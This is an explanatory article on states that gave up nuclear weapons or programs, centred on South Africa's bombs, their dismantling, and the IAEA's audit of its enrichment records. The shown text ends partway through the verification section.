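# States that gave up nuclear weapons or advanced weapons programs

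## What counts as giving up nuclear weapons, and which states have done it?

In nuclear rollback, a state gives up a nuclear arsenal or weapons program by dismantling it, transferring it to another country or accepting binding limits on it. Seven states did this between 1989 and the mid-2000s. South Africa dismantled bombs it had built in secret. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent Russia the warheads left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Libya handed over the pieces of an unfinished bomb program. Argentina and Brazil, which had never built a bomb, let each other's inspectors into nuclear plants they had kept closed to outsiders.

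Most countries have never had nuclear weapons or a program to build them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They held about 12,100 warheads in early 2024, according to *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection*, a guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit. *Sovereignty and trading states* (Bourdais Park and Chung, 2022) counts only four states that have given up finished weapons: South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Many more stopped at an earlier stage, including Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Libya, Argentina and Brazil. The number of states that "gave up the bomb" is therefore four, seven, or a dozen or more, depending on how far along a program has to be before ending it counts.

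### What a weapons program consists of

A working arsenal requires fissile material, a weapon design, a means of delivery (usually a bomber or a missile) and people who know how to put these together. Fissile material is the explosive, either uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Its atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction.

The uranium and plutonium used in weapons are both hard to get. Uranium from the ground contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and the rest is almost all uranium-238, a slightly heavier form of the same element. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants have to separate them by their tiny difference in weight. Today they usually do this by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in a long chain of centrifuges, each of which raises the share of uranium-235 a little.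 Most power reactors run on uranium at 3% to 5%. Uranium at 20% or above counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapon makers prefer about 90%. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can, with changes, enrich it for weapons, which is why enrichment plants attract so much suspicion even when their owners want only fuel. Reactors produce plutonium inside their uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant then extracts it chemically from the spent fuel.

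Making the material is usually the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon, as it was in South Africa. The country's engineers worked on a gun-type device, the simplest design, which fires one piece of HEU into another so that together they make up enough for a chain reaction. They tested a scale model with a non-nuclear projectile in May 1974 and had a full device, except for the HEU core, by the middle of 1977, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the report of the international inspectors who later went through the records. Work on enrichment had begun in the 1960s, but the pilot plant reached full operation only in 1977 and had not made enough HEU for one device until the second half of 1979, about two years after the rest of the device was ready.

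Libya got stuck at the same point. It had obtained drawings and instructions for a nuclear device from Pakistan, along with components for thousands of centrifuges, but it never enriched the uranium it needed for a weapon.

A usable bomb takes more than nuclear material. South Africa completed a device in November 1979 for an underground test, to show the world its capability, but never converted it into a bomb that an aircraft could drop. It completed its first prototype of a deliverable bomb in December 1982, and the first production model to pass all its engineering checks followed in August 1987. The IAEA attributed most of that delay to making the bomb safe and secure in storage, in delivery and in accidents. Expertise is harder to remove than material, since a government can melt down a uranium core but can do little about what its engineers remember. The remaining ability to build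 a weapon fairly quickly, without having one, is called latency.

### The treaty and the inspectors

The rules about who may have nuclear weapons come mainly from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as one that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. The treaty obliges these five to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, with no deadline. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003.

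The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations-system body based in Vienna, checks the promise through safeguards, which are closer to auditing than to detective work. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count, measure, seal and film it, then return to check that the records still match. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, kept almost 1,400 surveillance cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Safeguards aim to detect promptly the loss of a "significant quantity" of material, the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made. For HEU, that is 25 kg of uranium-235.

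How much this proves depends on how much of the country the agreement covers. Before 1991, South Africa had an older type of agreement that covered only particular facilities. Inspectors regularly visited a research reactor, a laboratory complex for radioactive material and a nuclear power station. They never found weapons work at any of them because it was going on elsewhere. The enrichment plant lay outside the agreement, and South Africa had no duty to declare it. A plant is "unsafeguarded" if its owner has not agreed to let inspectors check it, which may be legal.

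States that join the NPT without nuclear weapons must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. Iraq had such an agreement but still ran a large secret weapons program until the 1991 Gulf War (Kerr 2019, *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States*). Inspectors could confirm that what a state had declared was accurate, but they knew little about whether it was complete. In 1997 the IAEA's board therefore approved a model for an additional protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including undeclared ones. The agency considers itself able to vouch that a state has no hidden material only where both agreements are in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

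When the agency is satisfied on both counts, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The process is slow, and for 2024 the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both agreements. A 2026 statement by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, gives the same figure of 75 and reports that the evaluation of 63 other states was continuing.

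Most of this does not apply to the five recognized nuclear powers. The Arms Control Association notes that the NPT does not require them to accept safeguards, though all five have volunteered some civilian sites. Other treaty members have resented this arrangement for decades. The members met in 2026 for one of the treaty's periodic reviews. Six months later they were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), an analysis for the UN's disarmament research institute.

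### Four starting points

South Africa is the only country that built its own nuclear arsenal and then destroyed it. When its government stopped production in November 1989, it had six finished devices, plus the HEU core and some other parts of a seventh. Some accounts give a total of seven, which includes the unfinished one. Among them is the summary of *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley 2023), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). South Africa had not yet joined the NPT, so building the weapons broke no treaty.

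Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan built no nuclear weapons as independent states, but Soviet strategic (long-range) weapons were already on their soil when they became independent. Having weapons on their soil is different from having operational control, which is the ability to order a launch and carry it out. All three agreed to join the NPT as non-nuclear states, and their warheads went to Russia.

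Libya had promised under the NPT not to seek nuclear weapons and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It broke its obligations by secretly importing nuclear material and enrichment equipment. In December 2003, after months of talks with the United Kingdom and the United States, it publicly admitted this. It had no bomb and, Kerr writes, no ability to make one.

Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear weapons, but they did have enrichment or reprocessing work that international inspectors could not check. NTI says both countries considered acquiring nuclear weapons. They rolled back their programs by letting inspectors in through ABACC, a joint agency they set up in 1991 to account for the nuclear material in both countries.

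| State | What it had at its peak | Decision | Carried out | Who checked | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six finished bombs and parts of a seventh | 1989 | 1991 | IAEA, after the dismantling | No weapons; NPT member since 1991 |
| Ukraine | Soviet strategic warheads on its soil | 1992 pledge; joined NPT 1994 | 1996 | No IAEA check of the warheads; US-Russian treaty inspections | No weapons; NPT member; Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022 |
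| Belarus | Soviet strategic warheads on its soil | 1992 pledge; joined NPT 1993 | 1996 | As for Ukraine | No weapons of its own; NPT member; host to Russian tactical weapons |
| Kazakhstan | Soviet strategic warheads on its soil, and a store of HEU | 1992 pledge; joined NPT 1994 | 1995 | As for Ukraine | No weapons; NPT member |
| Libya | Centrifuge parts and bomb drawings; no weapon | 2003 | 2004 | IAEA, alongside the US and UK | No weapons; NPT member |
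| Argentina | Unsafeguarded enrichment plant; no weapon | 1990 | 1991–1994 | ABACC and IAEA | No weapons; NPT member since 1995 |
| Brazil | Unsafeguarded enrichment plant; no weapon | 1990 | 1991–1994 | ABACC and IAEA | No weapons; NPT member since 1998 |

For the three post-Soviet states, "carried out" means the year the last warheads left. For Argentina and Brazil, it means the years in which the inspection agreements were drawn up and came into force.

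Iraq is not in the table because its case shows more about what a victor can compel than about what a state will agree to. The UN Security Council imposed inspections and the destruction of Iraq's program when the country had just lost a war.

Verification was uneven. IAEA inspectors went through workshops and records in South Africa and Libya. But Kelley points out that there was no systematic international verification of disarmament in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which made the largest transfers. The warheads came under inspections agreed between the United States and Russia, and the IAEA only later applied ordinary safeguards to civilian material.

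### Weapons gone, or the means of making them

This section distinguishes between nuclear disarmament and denuclearization, though newspapers use the terms interchangeably. Neither has an agreed legal definition, so Kelley, a former US weapons engineer who took part in the inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, sets out his own in the SIPRI paper. He defines nuclear disarmament as the reduction, limitation or abolition of nuclear weapons or forces. He defines denuclearization as the elimination of the military infrastructure and materials needed to produce them, including what becomes of the HEU and plutonium.

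A state can disarm or denuclearize without doing the other, but Kazakhstan did both, in separate operations. It disarmed by sending the warheads to Russia. In 1994 the United States also flew out about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium in Project Sapphire, which Kelley classes as denuclearization because no weapons were involved. At 90% enrichment, that amount would be more than twenty significant quantities.

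Libya had no nuclear weapons to disarm, but its denuclearization was among the most thorough, and the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium gas feedstock. South Africa destroyed all its bombs but kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under safeguards, which it has used to produce medical isotopes. IAEA rules don't explain the difference, since any state that complies with its safeguards agreement may in theory hold such material. Kelley's explanation is that other governments by then trusted South Africa but did not trust Libya.

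"Gave up the bomb" therefore means different things for different states in the table. South Africa gave up weapons that it had made and knew how to make again. The three post-Soviet states gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union rather than made themselves. Libya gave up equipment it had bought but not yet got working. Argentina and Brazil gave up their secrecy, and with it the option of moving toward a bomb unobserved, but they could still legally enrich uranium.

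None of the seven was ever a recognized nuclear power under the NPT, which limits what their example can show. South Africa completed its first device almost thirteen years after the treaty's cutoff date, so it could join only as a non-nuclear state, after giving up its bombs. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had been part of the Soviet Union, a recognized power, but only Russia inherited that status. None of the five recognized powers has ever given up all its weapons. According to NTI, China appears to be adding to its stockpile, and the United States still has around 3,700 warheads after cutting its stockpile by about 88% from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. South Africa, which had six bombs, is the only example of a state destroying nuclear weapons that it built and controlled itself.

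## Why did South Africa build six bombs and then dismantle them?

South Africa's nuclear weapons program grew out of its uranium mining. The country began selling uranium to the United States at the end of the Second World War. Horton's *Out of (South) Africa* (1999) reports that in return it received training for more than ninety scientists and technicians, and later a research reactor, SAFARI-1, with fuel to run it. By 1969 South African scientists had their own enrichment method working in the laboratory. In 1971 the state began building the Y Plant, a pilot plant near Pretoria that later made the highly enriched uranium for all the bombs.

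South Africa's first work on nuclear explosives officially had a civilian purpose. In 1971 the minister of mines approved research into peaceful uses for nuclear blasts, such as digging harbors, which the United States was also studying at the time. The "peaceful" label deserves some suspicion, since the government treated even this work as top secret. In 1974 the prime minister, John Vorster, approved the development of a device and a test site in the Kalahari Desert. The people involved disagree about when this became a weapons program. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), de Klerk, the president who ended the program, dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974. Stumpf (1995), the nuclear official who chaired the committee that ran the dismantling, puts the change in about 1977. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington,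 1999) reports that officials of Armscor, the state arms company, put it in October 1978.

By the mid-1970s the government felt isolated and threatened. Apartheid, under which a white minority ruled and denied the black majority the vote, had left it with few allies. After a coup in 1974, Portugal gave up Angola and Mozambique. Cuban troops with Soviet backing began arriving in Angola in 1975 and eventually numbered 50,000. South Africa sent its own army into Angola in 1975 with covert American support, which the US Congress cut off in 1976. The United States also stopped supplying fuel for SAFARI-1 that year.

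In August 1977, South African engineers were preparing a "cold" test in the Kalahari. They planned to lower the first full-scale device into a shaft with depleted uranium in place of the missing HEU core, so there would have been no nuclear explosion. A Soviet satellite spotted the site before they could run the test. The Soviet Union told the United States, several governments protested, and Vorster's government abandoned the site.

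South Africa continued the program after the exposure stopped the test. In November 1977 the UN Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo, and in 1978 the government formally decided to build a deterrent. Stumpf argues that the American fuel cut-off was a mistake because it pushed South Africa toward the bomb and deprived the United States of what little influence it had. The dates only partly support his argument, since Vorster had approved an explosive device two years before the cut-off, although the openly military purpose came afterwards.

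P. W. Botha succeeded Vorster in September 1978, and the following July a committee he had set up recommended seven weapons. PPNN's *South Africa's Nuclear Deterrent Programme and Non-Proliferation Policy* (1993) records South African officials' explanation, given at a workshop in Zimbabwe in 1993, that with seven they could be sure of carrying out a test explosion even if some devices failed. Armscor took over the manufacture, but it could build weapons only as fast as the Y Plant supplied HEU. A runaway chemical reaction shut the plant in August 1979, and it delivered no more HEU until July 1981. After the first deliverable bomb, in 1982, Armscor finished fewer than one a year.

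Botha reviewed the program in September 1985 and kept the limit at seven bombs, although the country's position had hardly improved. About 400 people worked on the bombs at any one time. Stumpf puts the total cost below 680 million rand, or about $200 million at 1995 exchange rates.

### A strategy aimed at Washington

In April 1978 the government approved a strategy with three phases.

1. South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons.
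2. If an outside force threatened its territory, for example Cuban troops backed by the Soviet Union, it would secretly tell the United States and perhaps other powers about them.
3. If those governments still did not step in, it would announce the weapons publicly or explode one underground.

South Africa meant its bombs to influence Washington more than Moscow or Havana. It could not hope to win a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union, but it could give Western governments a strong reason to end a war before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Pabian (1995), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, calls this a "catalytic" deterrent because the bomb was supposed to trigger outside intervention. Babbage (2004), in *White Elephants*, more bluntly calls it blackmail. According to Stumpf, the strategy never got past the first phase.

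Using the bombs in battle made little sense. South Africa's leaders recognized that it would bring massive international retaliation, and they had few targets. In 1988, foreign ministry officials asked "against whom" anyone could effectively use such a weapon in the open, thinly populated terrain of southern Africa, and warned that the fallout would devastate the whole region. The government's most pressing danger was a revolt by its own black citizens, which nuclear weapons could not deter.

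De Klerk's statement to parliament that there had never been any intention to use the devices was a little too simple. Peter Liberman, a political scientist who interviewed dozens of the policymakers, heard a more complicated account, which Babbage retells. Andre Buys, who managed the weapons plant, set up a working group in 1983 because he worried that "nobody had actually sat down and worked out a proper strategy". The government did not approve the group's strategy until 1986 or 1987. In this account, South Africa would first make a public announcement or conduct an underground test, then detonate a bomb over the ocean 1,000 km to the south, and finally threaten to use its bombs on the battlefield in self-defense.

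A nuclear threat needs a credible weapon, which would help explain why Armscor spent years making a bomb that an aircraft could carry, even though an underground test needs no aircraft. Horton also relays a report that South Africa targeted Luanda, Angola's capital, to force the West to intervene if the Cubans invaded. The evidence fits a government that wanted to be able to threaten nuclear use but never planned to fight with nuclear weapons.

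### The war in Angola and the 1988 settlement

The strategy came closest to being tested in 1988. South Africa was still fighting in Angola, partly to keep control of neighboring South West Africa, now Namibia. The fighting had reached a stalemate around the town of Cuito Cuanavale when Cuba sent another 15,000 troops. By late May, some of Cuba's best units held a front of about 250 miles near the Namibian border. In June, South Africa activated its reserve force of 140,000.

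In July the South African government asked the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union for talks about joining the NPT. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, connect the request to a growing fear that the war would escalate. But the request is weak evidence of a decision to disarm. Pabian points out that in the late 1980s South Africa usually made such offers just before an IAEA conference was due to debate expelling it, and that the offers led the conference to keep postponing the question.

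South Africa's next steps also look more like hedging than disarmament. The two sides agreed to a cease-fire on August 5. Eight days later Foreign Minister Pik Botha (no relation to the president) told reporters in Vienna that his country could make a nuclear weapon if it wanted to. In September and October workers put up an iron shed over one of the old Kalahari shafts and pumped the water out, so that a test could go ahead if the cease-fire collapsed.

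Some writers have credited the bomb with ending the war. Horton calls it an "insurance policy" that secured Western intervention, and the South African scholar Renfrew Christie argued that activity at the test site got the Cubans to withdraw. Pabian answers that Christie relied on early Armscor statements that wrongly dated the shed to 1987. The corrected dates put the start of work after the cease-fire. Barletta and Ellington allow for a start as early as June, which would make the theory possible, but Armscor also said that the shed was there to reduce the risk of detection, which fits poorly with using it as a threat.

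South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed the final settlement in New York on December 22, 1988. Namibia would become independent, and the Cuban troops would go home.

### From the decision to the admission

P. W. Botha had a stroke within a month of the settlement and resigned in August 1989. De Klerk took over as acting president. He had known about the bombs for years as the minister responsible for mines and energy. He formally won the presidency in September. That month he told senior colleagues that ending the country's isolation would mean dismantling both apartheid and the nuclear program, and he appointed a committee of experts to work out how.

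Some accounts date South Africa's disarmament to 1989 and others to 1990–91 because they describe different steps. Babbage gives 1993, when the public found out. Most of the dates below come from Stumpf. An archive holds de Klerk's order, *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (1990).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | De Klerk approves dismantling in principle |
| February 1, 1990 | The Y Plant shuts down |
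| February 26, 1990 | De Klerk signs the written order |
| July 1990 | Technicians start taking the first bomb apart |
| Late June or early July 1991 | They finish the last one |
| July 10, 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| September 5–6, 1991 | The last HEU goes back from Armscor to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the civilian nuclear agency |
| September 16, 1991 | The safeguards agreement with the IAEA takes effect |
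| March 24, 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament |

South Africa therefore made the decision in 1989 and dismantled the bombs in 1990–91. Stumpf treats February 26, 1990 as the official end of the program because the instruction became binding in writing that day.

De Klerk chose to dismantle the bombs one at a time rather than destroy half of every bomb first, which would have disabled the whole arsenal sooner. South Africa therefore kept a shrinking deterrent until the last bomb was taken apart. The physicist who audited the work thought the slower method would also help the staff get used to the idea of disarming.

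The government then kept quiet about its former bombs for almost two years after joining the NPT. The treaty applies only from the day a state joins, so South Africa had no duty to declare bombs that no longer existed. Officials told the 1993 workshop that they had also worried about harsh treatment while the IAEA was preoccupied with Iraq's secret program, and that the country was going through a political transition. The silence added to suspicions in the United States and the African National Congress (ANC), the main black liberation movement, that the government was still hiding something, and the ANC demanded a full account. De Klerk gave parliament one in March 1993 and invited the IAEA to inspect the old weapons facilities, although his officials had destroyed the blueprints by then.

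### Testing the explanations

De Klerk told parliament that the cease-fire in Angola, the Cuban withdrawal and the end of the Cold War had made the deterrent "not only superfluous, but in fact an obstacle" to better foreign relations. The next day the CIA's *South Africa* (1993) summarized his explanation as "reduced regional threats", but this adds no independent support for it.

In *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2001) used his interviews and published research to test three models of why states build and scrap nuclear weapons. In the first, a state responds to threats. In the second, organizations inside the state, such as its nuclear agency and armed forces, push for policies that suit them. In the third, a state responds to economic incentives and foreign pressure to the extent that its leaders care about them. Liberman found partial support for all three models.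 He did not regard the case as a decisive test, because their predictions were weak and overlapped.

The security model fits the timing, since South Africa armed as its region grew more hostile and disarmed as the danger passed. But Liberman judged that the original threat was remote and that nuclear weapons were of limited use against it. He also found the confusion over strategy hard to reconcile with the model, because a government that builds a bomb to meet a particular danger ought to know early on how it plans to use the weapon.

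An even bigger problem is that the end of a threat explains why a state no longer needs its bombs but not why it destroys them. Liberman noted that keeping a few would not have endangered South Africa and that scrapping them saved little money. The program was still secret, so the government could have stopped production and left the six bombs in their vaults.

De Klerk's own later account suggests that he already wanted to end the program and that the reduced threat, with peace in Angola, made this easy to defend. In a 2017 interview with Möser, he said that the changed situation "robbed those who might have been against my decision" of their arguments. He also said that he had long thought it pointless to have such a weapon for what was really a bush war. Politicians' recollections can be self-serving, and one of the reasons he later gave doesn't fit the timeline. He listed the fall of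 the Berlin Wall, but he had announced his aim to colleagues in September 1989, before the Wall fell in November.

De Klerk reportedly stressed South Africa's isolation in September, which suggests that sanctions and the wish to rejoin the world were motives for dismantling the bombs. The United States had imposed broad sanctions in 1986 and banned nuclear cooperation until South Africa signed the NPT. According to de Klerk, Pik Botha advised him as the new president to repair foreign relations by releasing Nelson Mandela, the imprisoned ANC leader, and by dismantling the bombs and joining the treaty. Horton goes further, arguing that South Africa wanted above all to belong to the West, and that it first built the bomb to draw the West in and later gave it up for the same purpose.

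Sanctions alone don't explain the decision, because most of them were about apartheid and foreign governments would not lift those in return for South Africa signing the NPT. Stumpf says that officials understood this throughout the 1980s and saw no real benefit in joining the treaty without reform at home. Giving up the bomb became worthwhile only once de Klerk had decided to negotiate an end to white rule. The wish to end the country's isolation therefore explains the destruction of the bombs better than the reduced threat does, but only as part of that larger political change.

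Van Wyk and Möser added evidence from inside the government that earlier writers had lacked. In a foreign ministry memorandum from September 1988, after the cease-fire but before the final settlement, an unnamed author was already arguing against the bomb. He wrote that it had failed as a deterrent, because ANC attacks, boycotts and sanctions had all continued, and that revealing it might provoke the superpowers into striking first. The memorandum also records that Armscor wanted to develop the weapons further and that the AEC still favored a military use for nuclear technology.

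Liberman found that politicians made the decisive choices in both arming and disarming, and the documents fit that. The agencies' changes of heart, which look like good evidence for the bureaucratic model, made de Klerk's decision easier to carry out. Armscor had just completed a new $10 million weapons plant and drawn up plans for a nuclear missile, but by late 1989 it had lost interest in the bomb and saw a better future in satellites and conventional weapons. The AEC wanted to join the NPT quickly. The foreign ministry, which had gained influence by negotiating the Angola settlement, also wanted the bombs gone. De Klerk remembered no serious opposition.

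In *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions* (2002), Purkitt and Burgess criticized Liberman for leaving out political psychology. P. W. Botha might not have dismantled the weapons as de Klerk did. Pik Botha said he had urged both presidents to do so, and only de Klerk acted. But P. W. Botha fell ill so soon after the Angola settlement that nobody can know what he would have done in peacetime.

### Did de Klerk fear an ANC government with the bomb?

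By late 1989, anyone in de Klerk's position could see that the ANC might one day govern South Africa. Babbage makes the fullest case that he destroyed the weapons for this reason. She draws on the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who argued that new democracies join human rights treaties partly to restrain future governments. In her view, de Klerk used disarmament and the NPT in the same way, to "tie the hands" of a black-majority government that might use the weapons or pass them on. Her strongest argument is that no other nuclear state has destroyed its whole arsenal just because a threat went away.

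Niel Barnard, who headed the National Intelligence Service at the time, later said that keeping the bombs from the ANC had been an important reason for dismantling them, and that Mandela's closeness to Muammar Gaddafi of Libya had worried him. Van Wyk and Möser cite a foreign ministry memorandum from the time about a lunch with the AEC on November 14, 1989. It shows that the AEC wanted South Africa to join the NPT as soon as possible in view of a possible ANC takeover. De Klerk approved the dismantling that month.

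De Klerk never said he dismantled the bombs for fear that the ANC would misuse them, which weakens this explanation. Stumpf, who worked for him on the dismantling, said this fear was not the factor. He remembered a more practical worry, that handing power from a white minority to a black majority was already hard enough. "How would you hand the bombs over?" he asked. That was also a reason to destroy the bombs before a handover, but it didn't depend on distrust of the ANC.

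*Disarming Apartheid* (Möser, 2024) reexamines the question using new archives and interviews. According to MacKinnon's (2025) review, *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid*, Möser accepted that some white security officials may have had this fear but found no evidence that it drove the decision. That is hard to reconcile with Barnard's statement and the 1989 memorandum, unless Möser means evidence about de Klerk's own motives. MacKinnon also criticizes the book for saying little about black politics and the ANC's position on nuclear weapons, and suggests that ANC sources might have helped.

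The government also kept the highly enriched uranium from the bombs, which counts somewhat against Babbage. The ANC inherited that uranium, under IAEA safeguards, when it took office in 1994. If the previous government's main fear had been an ANC bomb, it could have tried to send the uranium abroad. On the present evidence, officials close to the decision feared leaving bombs to the ANC, but nobody has shown that this fear motivated de Klerk.

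The timing cannot show why South Africa disarmed, because too much happened at once. Between December 1988 and February 1990, the war in Angola wound down, de Klerk became president, the Berlin Wall fell, and de Klerk legalized the ANC and released Mandela. He signed the dismantling order fifteen days after Mandela's release. A government would have disarmed at about that time whether it was responding to a reduced threat, trying to escape sanctions, or preparing to hand over power.

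### No one bought the bombs

De Klerk did not give up the bombs as part of a deal. He approved the dismantling in secret, and South Africa had never admitted to having the weapons, so no foreign government could have offered anything in exchange for them. Barnard told Möser that he and others had drawn up a "wish list" of favors to ask from Western governments in return for joining the NPT, but the list never reached Washington or London.

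South Africa bargained over its signature on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Van Wyk and Möser attribute the delay between the order to dismantle and the signing partly to the government's hope of using its signature to regain a full role in the IAEA and closer nuclear cooperation with other African countries. De Klerk also feared that right-wing whites would see signing as a sell-out. According to MacKinnon, Möser found that the government wanted neighboring black-ruled states to join first, so that it could show its voters a diplomatic win, and that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly pressed those states to do so.

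Technicians began taking the first bomb apart in July 1990, before South Africa had signed the NPT or benefited from signing it. On August 31, in his *Letter from South African President De Klerk to President Bush* (1990), de Klerk was still discussing how South Africa might join the treaty. After South Africa signed, the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions, and in September 1991 South Africa regained the seat at the IAEA's General Conference that it had lost twelve years earlier.

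## How could inspectors tell that South Africa had kept nothing back?

When South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991, the IAEA had to audit a country that had run an unsafeguarded enrichment plant for about fifteen years. South Africa had melted the uranium from its bombs into ingots and locked them up, so inspectors could check it fairly easily by weighing the metal and measuring its enrichment. It was harder to show that South Africa didn't have more of it somewhere else.

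IAEA staff called these two problems correctness and completeness. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a US national laboratory's collection of inspectors' recollections, traces the phrase to a discussion in the office of Hans Blix, then the agency's director general. A declaration is correct if the state has what it lists, and complete if it has nothing else. Inspectors can check correctness by looking at what is listed. They can't check completeness that way, because they can't look at something they have never heard of, and no agency can search a whole country.

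Four days after the agreement took effect, the IAEA's member states asked Blix to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete. According to VERTIC (2021), a British group that studies how to verify treaties, that verification is still the only practical attempt to establish how much fissile material an enrichment program made outside safeguards.

### Fifteen years of paperwork

South Africa handed over its initial report, a list of all its nuclear material and facilities, on October 30, 1991. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the agency checked it. South Africa first offered the operating records of the Y Plant, which had made the HEU. A team of senior IAEA officials decided these weren't enough and also got the plant's accounting books and electricity figures, the books of the larger Z Plant, which made low-enriched fuel for a power station, and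 records of the uranium that South Africa had imported or moved between plants. Safeguards agreements require states to keep such records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

The team used each set of records to check the others. South Africa's enrichment method needed a lot of electricity, so a secret production run should have shown up in the power figures. Those figures began only in 1980, so they did not cover the first HEU run, from January 1978 to August 1979. The team compared the power figures with logs of which parts of the plant were working and how much uranium went in and came out. It checked some records at random and closely examined those from periods when output had risen or fallen. Inspectors also took many measurements of the uranium itself.

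To check whether the records were forged, the inspectors gave samples to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated the ink and paper. According to PNNL, they all confirmed the dates. The inspector in charge of the enrichment records, who reconstructed the plant's history with hand calculators, said he had never doubted the records because he came to recognize the quirks of the people who had filled them in. That is one man's impression, but faking fifteen years of logs that also agreed with one another would have been an enormous job.

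### The uranium-235 balance

An enrichment plant only sorts uranium-235 and doesn't make any, so whatever goes in must still be somewhere:

**U-235 fed in = U-235 in the product + U-235 in the waste + any increase in stock inside the plant + losses**

The waste is the leftover depleted uranium, which still contains some U-235. If inspectors know every other term, they can calculate how much U-235 the HEU should contain and compare the result with the HEU in the vault.

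There is so much waste that a small error in estimating its U-235 content could hide missing HEU. At a hypothetical plant with 400 tonnes of waste, the operators might believe that 0.46% of it is U-235 when the true figure is 0.45%. Their books would then show 1,840 kg of U-235 in the waste when there are only 1,800 kg. Someone could have taken the other 40 kg, which is more than one significant quantity, as HEU, and the books would still balance.

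South Africa's real error was much larger. The Y Plant's managers had measured their HEU carefully but had paid little attention to the waste, which was worth almost nothing. They stored it in hundreds of cylinders, in unmixed layers of varying composition. Cochran (1994) worked through the numbers in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group. South Africa estimated that the roughly 370 tonnes of waste averaged 0.456% U-235, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points, seven times the error in the invented example. Multiplying 370 tonnes by 0.071% gives about 263 kg. Doubling that for the usual 95% margin gives 526 kg, the figure South African officials published. By Cochran's estimate, the HEU should have contained 758 kg of U-235, give or take 526 kg.

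### Two gaps and how the IAEA explained them

The IAEA's calculations did not balance for either plant. Its 1992 report called the differences "apparent discrepancies" and attributed them to poor measurement. The Y Plant's discrepancy was the more worrying because the plant had made weapons material and there was less HEU on hand than the IAEA had calculated. The agency did not publish the size of this gap. South African officials said that the 526 kg margin was more than five times as large as the gap, which puts the gap below 105 kg. Cochran guessed that it was at least 88 kg, on the weak evidence that the officials would otherwise have said "six times". He reckoned that this was enough for about two bombs.

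A gap of 100 kg is unremarkable when the margin of error is 526 kg, but with that margin inspectors could not have used the balance to detect a theft of that size either. Cochran pointed out that better measurements of the waste might just as easily widen the gap as close it, and that only South Africa knew whether the missing U-235 was in the waste or hidden.

The inspectors therefore needed evidence that did not depend on the waste. Three of them describe how they got it in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995). They first went back through the records, especially those of HEU recovered after the Y Plant had closed, and this shrank the gap considerably. Then they set the balance aside and estimated how much HEU the plant could have made, using thousands of daily records of which separating units were running and what flowed through them, along with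 technical reports on problems such as chemical losses. The plant's capacity matched the amount of HEU that South Africa had declared.

I find this second check more persuasive than the balance, though it too relied on the operator's own logs.

The Z Plant's gap had a simpler cause. For one period its accountants entered standard values for the U-235 going into the waste instead of the much larger amounts shown in the operating logs. Baeckmann and colleagues report that samples from the stored waste agreed with the logs, and that correcting the books removed most of the gap.

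### Two places the inspectors had already visited

In September 1992, six months before de Klerk admitted that South Africa had built nuclear bombs, the IAEA reported that it had found "no evidence" that the country's inventory of material or list of facilities was incomplete. Both gaps were still open at the time. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the agency's report did not mention any signs of a weapons program.

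The inspectors had reason to suspect a weapons program. Demetrius Perricos, who led the later weapons checks, recalled that South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. Other governments had also told the inspectors about possible sites, and in 1992 the team asked to see two places that proved important.

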